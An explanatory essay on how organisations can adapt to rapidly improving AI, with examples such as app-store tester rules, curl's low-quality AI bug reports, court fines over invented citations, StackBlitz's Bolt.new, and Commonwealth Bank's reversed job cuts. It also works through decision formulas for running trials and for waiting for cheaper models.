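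App stores can make new accounts harder to misuse. Since November 2023, Google has required new individual developers to have a group of people test an app for two weeks before publishing it on Google Play. The minimum was initially 20 testers and was later reduced to 12. An AI agent that can fill in forms would still have to find testers, but the rule also makes publishing harder for honest beginners. Limits of this kind reduce the volume from each account by design. There is much less evidence about whether they improve the quality of what gets published.

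Changing the incentive to submit security reports can work better than limiting their number. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports the project had received that year described a genuine vulnerability. When a project pays for reports and AI can write them for almost nothing, someone may find it worthwhile to send hundreds of bad ones in the hope of a single payment. Ending the payments removes that motive, but it also stops rewarding skilled researchers. Anthropic says that maintainers have since gone from receiving mostly worthless AI reports to receiving good ones. If so, a rule designed to deter worthless reports may not suit maintainers who now have to repair genuine flaws faster.

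Some software companies have therefore started releasing security fixes faster. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oracle has moved to a monthly cycle for critical fixes. Its regular updates had been quarterly, so the average wait for the release of a finished fix should fall from about six weeks to two, though customers must still install it.

Courts change their procedures slowly, so it helps to have a draft rule on faked evidence in reserve. Under the draft, if someone shows that a recording could reasonably be an AI fake, the party who wants to use it must prove that it is probably genuine. The committee responsible decided not to propose the rule yet because courts had seen few such cases, but the draft is ready if they become common. This kind of preparation takes little work and does not commit anyone to adopting the rule.

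Courts have mostly dealt with invented legal citations after lawyers submit them. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a document that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide involving such errors. Fines may have discouraged some lawyers, but the problem still grew as more people used AI.

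### Designing for the next model

Businesses can also use lead time to develop products that models can't yet support. StackBlitz, which makes tools for writing software in a web browser, tried in early 2024 to build a product that turned a written description into a working web application. The available models weren't good enough, so it shelved the project. It returned to the idea after seeing what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, launched Bolt.new that October, and reported annualised revenue of about $20 million roughly two months later.

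StackBlitz could move quickly because it already had most of the other technology it needed. But companies that prepare for an ability that never arrives rarely publicise it, so one success is weak evidence of how often the strategy works. A firm can limit the risk by starting with things that are useful whatever happens, such as good records of its work and automatic tests of the results. It can then give each new model the same few difficult tasks, with generous time and help. A small team could do this in days, and the firm would learn more about its own prospects than it would from a public benchmark.

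### Small trials and hasty cuts

A trial shows whether a system works for a particular firm before the firm depends on it. McDonald's tested automated order-taking from IBM at more than 100 drive-through restaurants and ended the test in 2024, after customers shared videos of the system's mistakes. The company has more than 13,000 restaurants in the United States, so the failure affected less than 1% of them.

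Introducing a tool gradually can also show who benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer-service workers at different times, which let them compare workers who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained far more and the most skilled gained little, so a company with mainly expert staff would have learned that it had less reason to hurry.

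Commonwealth Bank of Australia acted before it had that kind of evidence. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the workers' union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were still needed and let the workers keep them. The system could handle some calls, but the bank didn't know how many would still need staff when it decided to cut the jobs.

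Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on what a failed launch would cost. Let q be the probability that the full system works, L the loss if it fails, k the cost of the trial and d the benefit that the firm gives up by waiting for the result. If the trial gives the right answer, it is better than launching at once when

k + qd < (1 − q)L.

Suppose a system has a 60% chance of working and a failed launch would cost a firm $1 million. A trial would avoid an expected loss of $400,000. It would cost $50,000 and, if the system works, delay $200,000 of benefits, for an expected cost of $170,000. If the firm could reverse a failed launch for $100,000, the expected loss without a trial would be only $40,000, so it would do better to skip the trial.

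### When is it better to wait for a cheaper model?

A company may also gain by delaying a purchase, because the same work will soon cost less. Suppose that a project costs K today, would save b a year once finished, and gets cheaper by a factor of r each year. A short delay saves money at the rate K × ln(r) and gives up savings at the rate b. Leaving interest aside, the company should buy once the time in which the project pays for itself is short enough:

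K/b < 1/ln(r), with both sides in years.

If agents could translate a firm's old software for $100,000 and save it $60,000 a year, the project would pay for itself in 20 months. If the price falls fivefold a year, the firm should go ahead only when the payback period is about seven and a half months or less. It should therefore wait until the price falls to about $37,000, which would take a little over seven months. With Zhu's much slower decline of 1.67 times a year, the payback limit is 23 months, so the firm should go ahead now. The right decision depends on how fast the price will fall, and researchers still disagree about that.

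The same uncertainty affects long contracts. A company that fixes today's price for three years pays three times today's annual cost. If it renewed each year and prices fell fivefold annually, it would pay only 1.24 times today's annual cost over the three years, so the long contract would need a 59% discount to be worthwhile. At Zhu's rate, 35% would be enough. Both figures assume that the company remains satisfied with today's performance and can easily change suppliers. Many companies move to the newest model instead, and its price may not fall.

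These calculations rest on price data, and there is little direct evidence of how firms that waited have fared. A firm that delays a project may lose more than that project's savings, because its staff also miss the chance to learn by using AI. Waiting is a particularly poor strategy for security work, because the falling prices that make defences cheaper also make attacks cheaper while the firm waits.
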